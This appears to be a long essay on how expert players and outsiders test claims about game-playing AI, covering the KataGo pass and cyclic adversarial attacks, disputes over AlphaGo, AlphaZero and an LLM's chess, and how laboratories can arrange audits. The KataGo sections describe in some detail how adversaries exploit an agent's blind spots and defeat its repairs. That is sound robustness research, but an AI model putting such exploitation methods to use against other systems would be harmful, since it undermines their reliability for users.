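The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, choosing moves with its policy network alone. At that setting, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

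*Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, where several of the researchers worked, shows how the adversary won. The adversary secured one corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo and scattered weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed before doing so. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and it won under the scoring rules.

Those were the Tromp–Taylor rules, which computer Go uses because software can apply them without judging which stones are doomed. Every stone still on the board counts as a point for its owner. A connected area of empty points counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones.

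This invented position on a 7 by 7 board shows the effect. W is a white stone, B is a black stone and a dot is an empty point. KataGo is White and moves next.

```
. . . W B . .
. . . W B . .
. . . W B . .
B . . W B . .
. . . W B . .
. . . W B . .
. . . W B . .
```

White can capture the black stone on the left edge with correct play, so two human players would agree to remove it. If White passes and then Black passes, the Tromp–Taylor rules leave it on the board. The 20 empty points on the left then border stones of both colours, so neither player scores them.

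| | White | Black | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree that the stone is dead | 7 stones + 21 points = 28 | 7 stones + 14 points = 21 | White wins by 7 |
| Tromp–Taylor rules | 7 stones + 0 points = 7 | 8 stones + 14 points = 22 | Black wins by 15 |

The table leaves out the bonus that White normally gets for moving second.

### Was it only a technicality?

Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games. They argued that any human opponent would have conceded the doomed stones, and that the researchers had exploited a scoring rule that nobody uses over the board. Some added that KataGo behaved as its users wanted, because people find it annoying when a program insists on capturing stones that are obviously dead.

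Their most specific objection was that KataGo was trained under a modified version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, in which a player doesn't have to capture stones inside territory that is "pass-alive". A group is pass-alive if the opponent could never capture it, even if its owner passed on every turn. If the modification covered the adversary's stones, KataGo had played correctly by the rules it was trained on, and the researchers had scored the games by different ones.

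The researchers replied that the modification made no difference in their example games, and the small position above shows why. If White passed on every turn, Black could fill the left side and capture the white wall, so the wall is not pass-alive and White loses under the modified rules too. One of the critics looked up the definition, reached the same conclusion and withdrew the objection.

KataGo also receives the current rules as input, and the researchers had turned off an option that makes it pass sooner against people. With enough search, it calculated that it would lose if both players passed, and played on. So it had the right rules, but its network had not learned to recognise the danger without looking ahead.

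David Wu, who created KataGo, tried to reproduce the result. He found that the network alone was likely to pass in the published positions, but he couldn't get KataGo to pass there once he added even a tiny amount of search. People discussing his test suggested that the results might differ because he had a newer version, because the researchers' changes to the program had broken something, or because the part of KataGo that plays matches against itself had a bug.

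The researchers' own figures also show that very little search could defeat the attack. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the positions a program examines before each move. With 8 visits, KataGo lost 88 per cent of its games to an adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15 per cent to one that assumed KataGo wasn't searching. People normally use far more than 8 visits. Wang and colleagues later reported that Wu had confirmed the pass attack, but they didn't say in their paper which of the three explanations was right. An auditor who gets a different result should first repeat the test with the same version, code and settings.

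The players were right that this fault hardly mattered to anyone who used KataGo normally, but wrong to call it only a scoring dispute.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers then removed the disputed behaviour by changing KataGo so that it couldn't pass while it still had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The old adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. The change made little difference to KataGo's normal strength. Against the original, the new version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits.

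The researchers trained another adversary against the changed program, and it found a way to win without relying on passing. It let KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a large ring, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo lost enough stones to lose the game under any rules. A reasonable human player would have seen the danger and saved the ring.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture, when it was too late to prevent it.

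To find out why, the researchers compared a ring with a position that differed by one stone, which broke the circle. KataGo's network processed the two similarly until its 26th layer, where a few groups of artificial neurons responded very differently. This suggests that the ring causes the misjudgement, though it doesn't fully explain the error.

This adversary was much more expensive to train. It used about 14 per cent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, but it kept winning when KataGo searched deeply:

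| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to prevent early passes | no search | original | 1,048 | 100% |
| Changed to prevent early passes | 4,096 | original | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unchanged | 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unchanged | 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| Unchanged | 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on the attack | 32 | original | 50 | 0% |
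| May 2023, trained on the attack | 4,096 | retrained | 400 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on the attack | 100,000 | retrained | 40 | 17.5% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already stronger than any person. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search clearly helps, but the figures for very deep search are imprecise. The 72 per cent result comes from only 50 games, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 84 per cent.

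An amateur can beat the adversary, the adversary can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat the best professionals. The adversary had therefore learned to defeat KataGo without becoming a strong Go player.

### Kellin Pelrine's wins

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without help from a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

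The researchers had no connection with the bot's operator, so they hadn't chosen settings that suited the attack. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

Without further training, the trained adversary did badly against other programs. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, because it still chose moves based on the replies KataGo would have made. Pelrine understood the general idea and could adapt it. Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, which is good evidence that the weakness is not peculiar to KataGo.

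The researchers also put their adversary on KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. The public games confirmed that it could beat strong programs with the cyclic attack and that novices could beat it. Wu and other Go programmers confirmed the attack too, which made it hard to dismiss as a technicality.

### The repairs

In mid-December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's public training so that 0.08 per cent of its practice games began from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. He kept the share small so that KataGo wouldn't get weaker in normal games.

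The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Against a May 2023 version of KataGo, it won none of 50 games at 32 visits and 119 of 2,050 with less search. Somebody who tested the repair with the old attack would have concluded that the repair had worked.

The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions of KataGo, using about half as much computing power as its original training. The adversary won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring but set it up a little differently. KataGo had learned to deal with the examples it was shown but not to judge rings in general.

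The repair did increase the resources the attack needed for each win. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make a successful attack impractical.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this and other defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The defences were training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defence, mostly with new forms of the cyclic attack. So a laboratory that announces a repair needs to show how the repaired agent does against an opponent that has had time to adapt to it.

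### What the number of attempts means

Professionals and hobbyists had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited either weakness before the researchers did. People usually consult a strong program to learn good moves, and the adversary's moves would be terrible against anyone else. A weakness can therefore go unnoticed through years of public use if nobody has a reason to play badly on purpose.

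The number of people who try also matters. If one team in 10,000 would think of a winning trick, the chance that at least one of the Arena's 3,193 teams would try it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,193 = 0.27.

There was almost a three in four chance that no team in the Arena would find such a trick. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it would have required about 30,000 teams. Both figures assume that every team worked alone, but players shared ideas, which spreads a good trick quickly and may also lead many teams to try the same things.

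The games a player loses while looking for a trick are little evidence of how well the trick works. Suppose he loses 190 games while experimenting, settles on a plan and then wins 9 of the next 10. He has won 4.5 per cent of all his games but 90 per cent of those played with the plan, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 55 to almost 100 per cent. If he decided to count only those ten games after seeing the results, he may have picked out a lucky streak. He should write the plan down before playing a new series against the same version of the agent, and the auditor should count every game in that series.

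## Which objections should a reviewer believe?

The Go players who dismissed the first attack on KataGo as a scoring dispute knew the game far better than most AI researchers, but they were still partly wrong. A reviewer has to decide how seriously to take such an objection, often without being able to play the game. Other experts have been completely wrong, usually for reasons a reviewer can learn to spot.

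### Old games and a new AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind announced the result the following January, having already arranged a match with Lee Sedol for March. Professionals studied the games against Fan, and most expected Lee to win. *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a blog post that collected predictions, reports that almost none of the world's strongest players believed AlphaGo would win. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. On the eve of the match, 75 to 85 per cent of voters in most polls chose Lee.

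The professionals had detailed reasons. According to a user of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, Myungwan Kim, a professional of the highest rank, thought that AlphaGo followed common patterns too closely, played good moves at the wrong time and didn't understand sente, the art of keeping the initiative. The programmer Rémi Coulom pointed to a limit in the design of AlphaGo's network. The first layer combined information from up to 2 points away, and each of the next 11 layers extended this by 1 point, for a total of 13. Opposite edges of a Go board are 18 points apart, so the blog's author expected AlphaGo to misjudge fights that affected each other across the board. The arithmetic is correct, but AlphaGo also searched ahead, so it didn't depend on the network alone.

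AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, but the professionals had judged it on games played by an earlier version, and they may have been right about those games. According to CNRS News, DeepMind's own engineers accepted that the version that beat Fan would have lost to Lee, but they said the current one was much stronger.

A few people allowed for the possibility that AlphaGo had improved since its match against Fan. Changhyuk Yoo, the head coach of the Korean team, said Lee Sedol would win easily if AlphaGo was only as strong as it had been then, but that nobody knew how much it had improved. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation, who had heard more about the program, gave each side a 50 per cent chance in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Jonathan Schaeffer, who designed the program that solved draughts, overlooked the possible improvement despite his knowledge of AI. He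 said in the same article that he would put his money on the human because AlphaGo lacked experience.

DeepMind could have reduced the uncertainty by publishing the results of games between the two versions. Readers would have had to discount the Elo difference because the programs were so similar, but they would have had some evidence about the agent in question.

AlphaGo had weaknesses. The University of Alberta reports that Lee had only ten early games to study, yet he won the fourth game of the match. According to a comment in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, he won it because of his "really brilliant" move 78. So Lee could find a weakness during play and still lose the match heavily.

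### The AlphaZero "hoax"

After AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, a Lichess user called mdinnerspace wrote in a post titled *AlphaZero is a hoax* that Stockfish had run on an ordinary laptop and AlphaZero on a supercomputer. He added that when Stockfish 8 analysed the games on several processors, it rated Stockfish's play at only 2200 to 2300 and found many mistakes in every game.

Other users checked these claims. DeepMind's paper contradicts the claim about the laptop, a mistake Nakamura had also made. The "supercomputer" claim came from confusing training with play. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate training games, but AlphaZero ran on only four in the match.

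One user ran Stockfish at 35 million positions a second, half its speed in the match, and reproduced every "suspicious" Stockfish move he tried. He explained that Stockfish often rates a move as a mistake when it hasn't searched as deeply as the copy that played it. People with slow computers were therefore checking the moves with a weaker version of Stockfish than the one that had played them. He agreed that AlphaZero had the more powerful machine and said he only wanted to correct two false rumours.

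The same thread repeated Romstad's sound complaint about the fixed time of one minute per move. A reviewer who dismissed the thread because of its title would have missed this complaint, but it would have been a worse mistake to treat the complaint as evidence for the hoax claim.

On TalkChess, Vinvin started from real faults in the match and concluded that AlphaZero was "not that strong". He also noticed that its rating had stopped rising between 300,000 and 700,000 training steps and decided that it had peaked. Guenther replied that its progress in Go had also seemed to stop before resuming, and Vinvin then limited his claim to that network configuration. Lyudmil Tsvetkov went further and wrote that chess needed knowledge-based methods that DeepMind would "never quite get". AlphaZero then beat Stockfish again in the 2018 rerun.

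Eelco de Groot accepted that Stockfish would play a bit better with more memory and control of its clock, but thought it might still have lost the same 28 games.

Some objections in these threads made no prediction, so no test match could settle them. One Lichess user said that calling a computer a chess champion was like crowning a bulldozer the champion of sumo wrestling. That objection is about what deserves to be called playing.

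### Did a language model call a chess engine?

On 18 September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. The same day Grant Slatton reported on Twitter that it played chess at about 1800 Elo. It easily beat Stockfish level 4, which he put at 1700, and lost respectably to level 5, at 2000. He had earlier failed to get GPT-4 to play even at 1000.

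Hobbyists needed very little software to test this. They gave the model the list of moves so far, in the notation people use to publish games, and it continued the list. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) tried to reproduce the result in Slatton's post, ran hundreds of games and estimated the model's rating at about 1750.

Reports differed on how often the model broke the rules. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) reported no illegal moves in at least a few thousand on Lichess, where anyone could play the model. Another tester reported that 99.7 per cent of the model's moves were legal in 150 games against Stockfish. At that rate, about 11 per cent of games would contain an illegal move if the model made 40 moves in each, and the chance of 2,000 legal moves in a row would be only 0.25 per cent. The two testers probably used different prompts or settings.

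The suspicion of cheating spread in November 2024, when the blogger Dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. Dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest setting, and the old gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than the others, including newer models. Readers wondered whether OpenAI had made the model recognise chess and pass the game to an engine.

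In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, a Hacker News discussion started by crescit_eundo, one user suggested that OpenAI had treated chess as a benchmark worth winning and later dropped the trick. Another agreed completely and linked to a request to add chess tests to a set of evaluations. The request shows that someone wanted to measure the model's chess, but it isn't evidence of a hidden engine.

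A commenter on dynomight's blog offered to bet that OpenAI had cheated. He argued that language models shouldn't be able to play chess beyond the opening, that the other models' failures confirmed this, and that the one success must therefore be fake. By that reasoning, no game the model played could have been evidence against his claim.

Carlini had already run an experiment that bears on the question, though he wasn't investigating the suspicion:

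1. He took puzzles from real Lichess games and gave the model all the moves that led to each position.
2. He used a program to find a different sequence of moves that reached the same position. These moves were legal but absurd, such as giving away a queen for nothing.
3. He gave the model the new sequence and asked it to solve the same puzzle.

The model solved only about half as many puzzles with the absurd sequences. An ordinary engine would have done equally well with both, because it chooses a move almost entirely from the current position. Carlini suggested that the model might be imitating weaker players after seeing bad moves, or that the strange sequence might have made it lose track of the board.

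He also tried the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model replied by bringing out its own king, as people often do when joking, but a strong engine would have exploited the mistake.

Dynomight argued, as the Hacker News user derefr recalled, that a secret connection to a chess engine would be fragile and known to everyone in the company. He then looked for chess ability in other models. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Willison (2024) reports that GPT-4o became almost as good as the older model when the prompt included three worked examples and told it to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next. Dynomight's main explanation was that models play much worse when the game is presented as a conversation.

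Willison also quotes a December 2023 OpenAI paper reporting that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. These games are a plausible source of chess skill in the related model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, although OpenAI didn't say that model was trained on them.

These results make a hidden chess engine very unlikely. They can't rule out derefr's variation, in which OpenAI passed chess games to a second language model with extra chess training, because such a model might also be sensitive to prompts and earlier moves. Derefr accepted that his idea was probably wrong, and OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing what handled the requests. The assumption behind the reader's bet also looks weaker now. In August 2025, general language models played a chess tournament organised by Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. The Spectator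 still found serious errors after the openings but called the games a "huge step forward".

### A position said to defeat computers

Players can also correct a false claim that an AI agent has a weakness. In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute, named after the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, published a chess position as part of its research into how human thought differs from computation. Capital letters below are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and White is to move.

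```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The institute wrote that a chess computer would normally expect Black to win but an average player should see a draw (quoted in ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness*). The institute's leader, James Tagg, said the puzzle needed more calculation than today's supercomputers could manage (Futility Closet, 2020).

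The chess master Sagar Shah thought any decent player would see that White can't lose. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are stuck as long as White's pawns stay where they are. Only the three bishops can move, and they all move on dark squares. White's pawns stand on light squares, so the bishops can't take them, and White's king can keep moving between light squares until the game is drawn.

Engines do misjudge the position. Doggers reports in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Stockfish 8 still gave −28 after five minutes, a score that puts Black ahead by the equivalent of 28 pawns. In zenpawn's TalkChess thread *Penrose Puzzle*, Dann Corbit ran two other engines for ten minutes each. Komodo ended at −33.13 and Houdini at −25.03.

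Both engines nevertheless chose to move White's king, which keeps the draw. Corbit also noticed that Houdini's evaluation stayed at −25.03 from the 18th round of its search to the 48th, although a side that is really winning should eventually improve its position.

Another user, Jouni, called it a bad test because all four of White's king moves draw. White has seven legal moves, so a program choosing at random would pass more than half the time. Playing the position to the end is a better test, since the program has to avoid the wrong pawn moves every turn.

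H. G. Muller rejected the claim about supercomputers. A program can work out that only the bishops are free, which reduces the problem to three bishops against a king. He estimated that a computer could calculate every such position in about a tenth of a second. Ordinary engines don't do this because their developers build them to beat other engines, and those games seldom reach such positions.

Penrose later conceded that programs such as Fritz and Stockfish "played correctly and achieved a draw", as Futility Closet quotes him. Only some programs on low skill settings went wrong. They avoided repeating moves, lost their bishops one at a time and eventually let White's pawn become a queen.

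The institute correctly predicted that engines would misjudge who was winning, but this didn't defeat them as it had expected. Nor would the engines' error show that human minds can do something computers can't. Friedel (2017), in *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?*, found neither the position nor the logic of the experiment compelling. Corbit overstated the defence when he suggested that the evaluations could be called correct because Black has so many more pieces. An evaluation should help to predict the result, and −28 indicates an easy win for Black in a position that is drawn. Anyone who uses an engine to judge an agent's moves should be careful with blocked positions.

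### Why experts get it wrong

Experts judge an agent by how they would think themselves because they are attached to human play. Kim may have been right that AlphaGo didn't understand sente, but understanding sente doesn't in itself score points in Go. His objection would have been stronger if he had shown that this fault made AlphaGo lose points and that the March version still had it.

A critic's stake in a rival program is a reason to want an independent test, but it doesn't make the objection false. Romstad and Leela's developers both had such a stake, and their complaints were largely right. People who make the original claim have interests too. The Penrose Institute, for example, published its chess position while introducing itself to the public.

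Selective clips can support almost any opinion. Carlini shows gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solving a puzzle rated 2600 with a queen move that looks like a blunder, and missing another puzzle where it only had to push a pawn. Either clip alone would be misleading, so he tested the model on several thousand puzzles and plotted its success rate against puzzle difficulty.

A suspicion can seem better supported just because many people repeat it. Dynomight wrote that "many, many people" had suggested a hidden engine, but they were mostly reacting to the same chart, so each additional comment added little evidence. A single new experiment, like the one Carlini had run, provided more evidence than all of those comments together.

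### How to weigh an objection

1. **Restate it as something that can be checked.** "The match was a hoax" could become "Stockfish 8 won't play these moves with 64 threads and a minute per move". If the critic can't accept any such version, he may be objecting to the meaning of a word such as "plays" or "understands".
2. **Ask what result would change if it were true.** Subtracting Muller's estimate for the small hash table, 10 to 16 Elo, from AlphaZero's lead of 100 leaves 84 to 90, or about 62 or 63 points in 100 games instead of 64. The objection could be entirely correct and AlphaZero would still have won.
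3. **Look for a reproduction.** Check that it used the same version and settings, and whether the person who ran it has a stake in the answer. A failed reproduction on a much slower computer is weak evidence.
4. **Ask the authors for the missing record.** For AlphaGo this was the result of games between the old and new versions. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct it was a list of the software that handled each request.
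5. **Separate "the conditions were unfair" from "the agent is weak".** The first is a reason to repeat the match under better conditions. The second needs evidence from the agent's own games.

It also helps to compare how likely a piece of evidence is under each explanation. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20 per cent suspicion of a hidden engine. He thinks there would be a 5 per cent chance of Carlini's result with an engine, perhaps because of some strange fault in the connection, and a 50 per cent chance without one. By Bayes' rule, his suspicion should fall to

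(0.20 × 0.05)/(0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.024,

or about 2.4 per cent. The starting figures are guesses, but writing them down shows which evidence matters. If a result is equally likely under both explanations, it should leave the suspicion at 20 per cent.

### Ten objections and their outcomes

| Objection | How people checked it | What the authors changed | Did the main result survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
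| AlphaGo was too weak to beat Lee Sedol | The match itself | DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo before the match | Yes, AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| AlphaZero's win was a hoax | Users compared the rumours with the paper and reproduced Stockfish's moves | Nothing in response to this claim | Yes |
| Stockfish had poor settings in 2017 | Players ran test matches, and DeepMind played 1,000 new games | More memory, tablebases and a normal clock | Yes, but the lead fell from 100 Elo to 52 |
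| AlphaStar won through bursts of clicks and a view of the whole map | Players measured its actions in replays | A clarification, then a camera and stricter limits | The ten wins did, but not the claim that speed and the view were irrelevant |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct called a chess engine | Hobbyists tried absurd move sequences and new prompts | Nothing known | Yes, a hidden engine is very unlikely |
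| The Penrose position defeats chess programs | Players ran engines on it | Penrose conceded that the main programs draw | The wrong evaluations did, but not the claim of defeat |
| DeepMind's chess network without search lacked the right baseline | Leela's team ran puzzles, and DeepMind held a tournament | Leela added as a baseline, with a new title and aim | The rating against people did, but not the claim to be strongest |
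| Atari agents had beaten only a weak human tester | Researchers compared scores with world records | DeepMind still used the tester in 2020 | The scores did, but "superhuman" failed in most games |
| KataGo had lost only on a scoring technicality | A critic looked up the rule, and researchers blocked early passes | A second attack that worked under any rules | Yes, in a stronger form |
| OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2 | Players compared its 17 heroes with the full list | Nothing for the public games | Yes, but only for the reduced version |

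The table can't give an error rate for players' objections because its famous cases are a selected sample. People remember an objection if it forced a laboratory to repeat an experiment or turned out to be spectacularly wrong, but forget the many forum posts that nobody tested. To estimate how often players are right, somebody would have to collect every objection to a fixed set of papers before the outcomes were known, then follow up each one.

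### A player as a referee

A journal or conference could get an expert's objections before publication by adding a player to its usual referees. There is no well-known case of this, but referees are usually anonymous, so it may have happened unnoticed. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, but his job was to supervise the games, not to review the paper.

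The editor could look for candidates among tournament organisers, volunteers who maintain rating lists and moderators of record-keeping sites. If a paper compares two engines, the losing engine's developers know its settings best but have an obvious interest in the result. The editor could ask one of them about the configuration and have an independent tester check the answer.

A player shouldn't have to judge the training method or decide whether to accept the paper. The editor could instead send a few specific questions:

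- Did the opponent or baseline have its normal settings, and was it the strongest one available?
- Do the recorded games support the paper's description of how the agent plays?
- Have players already used the strategy that the paper calls new?
- Which missing game, log or setting could change the main conclusion?

The player would need the manuscript, the replays or game files, and enough time to go through a random sample as well as the examples the authors chose. He should declare any connection with the agent or its rivals and agree to keep the material confidential. If the conference hides authors' identities from referees, the editor should warn him that he may easily recognise a famous agent from its games.

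The other referees should see the player's report and the authors' reply before they make a recommendation. If the player finds that a baseline had the wrong settings, the referees can ask for a new match without concluding that the agent is weak. The journal could publish the report with the paper, so players who raise the same objection later can see whether somebody has already tested it.

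## How a laboratory can arrange an audit by players

A journal's referees see a paper after the laboratory has chosen the opponent, run the games and drafted the announcement. A laboratory that brings players in earlier can still change all three. It first has to find out whether players with the right expertise exist, then decide what to give them, whom to ask, when to ask them and how to answer their objections.

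### Does the claim have an audience?

Players can check a claim well if the rules are public, games are easy to replay, records go back years, and the people who know those records are free to disagree with the laboratory. Chess, Go and NetHack meet all four conditions. An unreleased game usually fails them, because only the studio's staff know it. The laboratory can sometimes supply what is missing, for example by publishing the rules and a replay viewer. Otherwise it can hire professional testers and make a narrower claim.

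Parts of mathematics meet the conditions too. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a number theorist at the University of Manchester, has catalogued more than 1,200 of them on a public website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" in a reply quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researchers involved deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

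The mathematician Mark Sellke had written more carefully that the problems were "listed as open", but Weil's post treated their status on one website as a fact about mathematics. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, understated what the model had done, writing that it had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, which people at OpenAI then described wrongly. Bloom could correct them in one post because he had decided what "open" meant, and OpenAI could have asked him beforehand.

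The site's users can be just as quick. On Christmas morning that year, Kevin Barreto posted what he and a friend believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

Even keen players can't audit a laboratory's claims if each check takes too long. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. A laboratory that released thousands of hours of video without replay files or an index would create the same problem for players.

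### What to release

Outsiders need enough material to repeat the part of the experiment they doubt. Each item in this table would have settled or at least narrowed a dispute about a well-known agent.

| What to release | What it should include | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| All games | Losses, side matches, abandoned runs and the number of attempts | Whether the team that reportedly won ten games against OpenAI Five had a repeatable trick |
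| Settings for both sides | Clock, memory, hardware and opening book, with a test match for each unusual choice | How much the fixed clock and small memory cost Stockfish against AlphaZero |
| Harness | Code, prompts and a dated list of changes | How much of Gemini's early lead over Claude in Pokémon came from its tools |
| Action timing | The time of every action, the limits in force and what the agent could see | Whether AlphaStar's average speed hid faster bursts in battle |
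| Model version | The exact version behind each result, and games between versions | How much AlphaGo had improved between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol |
| Request logs | The software that produced each move | Whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct called a chess engine |
| Playable access | A fixed version that outsiders can challenge | Whether newer versions of Stockfish could beat AlphaZero |

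The number of attempts can change what a result means, and laboratories can easily leave it out. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is a good example to follow. Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and difficult. It published its code and gave each AI model one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

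Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with bigger budgets and varied setups, and reported these results separately. Astra solved five of the problems at least once. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. An announcement listing only the successes would have made each solution look at least 30 times cheaper than it was.

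The laboratory can release the agent, let people play against it on a server, or keep it private. Letting anyone download a program that only plays Go does little harm. A general language model can do much more than play, so the laboratory may prefer a server that accepts only legal moves. The laboratory should keep the same version throughout the audit so that an auditor who finds a weakness can show it to others. Auditors also need enough games to experiment.

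A laboratory that refuses all access to its agent can still ask players to check its score and conditions. But it shouldn't claim that the agent is hard to exploit, because nobody outside the laboratory has had a chance to try.

### Whom to ask

A group with several kinds of expertise would catch much that a group of champions would miss. Strong players can judge whether an odd move is good and can test the agent in play. Tool-makers, such as engine programmers and authors of tool-assisted runs, know which settings matter and can reproduce a result. People who verify records routinely check whether a video, a log and a total match, and they often remember who used a trick first. The group should also include someone who enjoys playing badly on purpose, because the program that beat KataGo used moves that no strong player would normally try.

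Suppose each of ten auditors has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a particular fault. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − 0.20)¹⁰ = 0.89.

If each of ten players has a 20 per cent chance of noticing an error, and their chances are independent, there is about an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them will notice it. Players who all learned the game in the same way are likely to overlook the same things, so their combined chance could be much closer to 20 per cent. A varied group brings it nearer to 89 per cent.

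Every auditor should declare any rival program, record or job that the result could affect. An interest needn't disqualify an auditor, as TLO's advice on AlphaStar's action limits showed, but someone else should repeat any test the conclusion depends on.

The laboratory can pay auditors for their time or offer a bounty for each fault. A bounty pays nothing to someone who spends a week confirming that the claim is sound, and it may encourage people to exaggerate small faults or keep their ideas to themselves. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, add that rewards may weaken the motivation of people who already look for faults unprompted. A reasonable compromise is to pay the invited auditors by the hour and offer the public a bounty for faults that others can reproduce. Eight auditors working 30 hours each at $60 an hour would cost $14,400, less than the roughly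 $20,000 that Epoch AI spent on computing for its main test.

The agreement should settle a few points before anyone sees the results:

- The auditors may publish what they find, including anything that damages the claim.
- The laboratory may correct factual errors and reply, but it can't veto the report.
- If a fault is dangerous, the laboratory may ask for a delay that ends on a fixed date.
- The report lists what the auditors tried and how long they spent, even if they found nothing. "No weakness found" means little after two hours of play.

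### Before publication, at release and afterwards

In May 2026 OpenAI had another result about an Erdős problem, and this time it asked mathematicians to check it first. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof that he was wrong. Two OpenAI researchers, one of them Sellke, asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the theory it used.

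When OpenAI (2026) announced the result, it published the proof with an abridged record of the model's reasoning and a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians. That paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the result and shortened the argument. The model had built its construction from many primes, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that one was enough. Bloom, who had publicly corrected OpenAI in October, called the original proof "completely valid".

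The nine names represent fewer than nine independent checks. Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail, so he discussed what it showed about AI. When he first heard of the result on a video call, he misunderstood it and spent the evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture, which would have alarmed him more than the actual result. A laboratory can prevent such confusion by giving every auditor the exact claim in writing.

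The paper lists the mathematicians' grants, and OpenAI isn't among the funders. One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI, according to Quanta Magazine. His move matters little for a published proof, because other mathematicians can check every step. Readers can't check a private game-playing agent that way, so its auditors should disclose job offers as well as funding, and update their declarations if anything changes.

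An audit before publication gives the laboratory time to repeat a match or rewrite a sentence. But only a few people can take part, and the laboratory usually picks them. It can reduce this problem by letting the community nominate some of the auditors.

At release, thousands of people can examine the claim, and some will have ideas that the invited group never considered. The laboratory should keep staff free that week to answer them. But by then news sites may have repeated the claim, and few of their readers will see a correction.

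Some faults take much longer to find, as KataGo's did. A laboratory could reopen the audit after three months, again after a year, and whenever it announces a repair.

### A log of objections and answers

Objections to a famous agent soon spread over several forums, and people keep raising points that somebody has already tested. The laboratory can collect them in a public log, with an entry for each objection that gives

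- the sentence in the announcement that it disputes
- the evidence, with the version and settings
- a test that could decide the matter
- the laboratory's answer and its date
- any change to the claim, with the old wording still visible.

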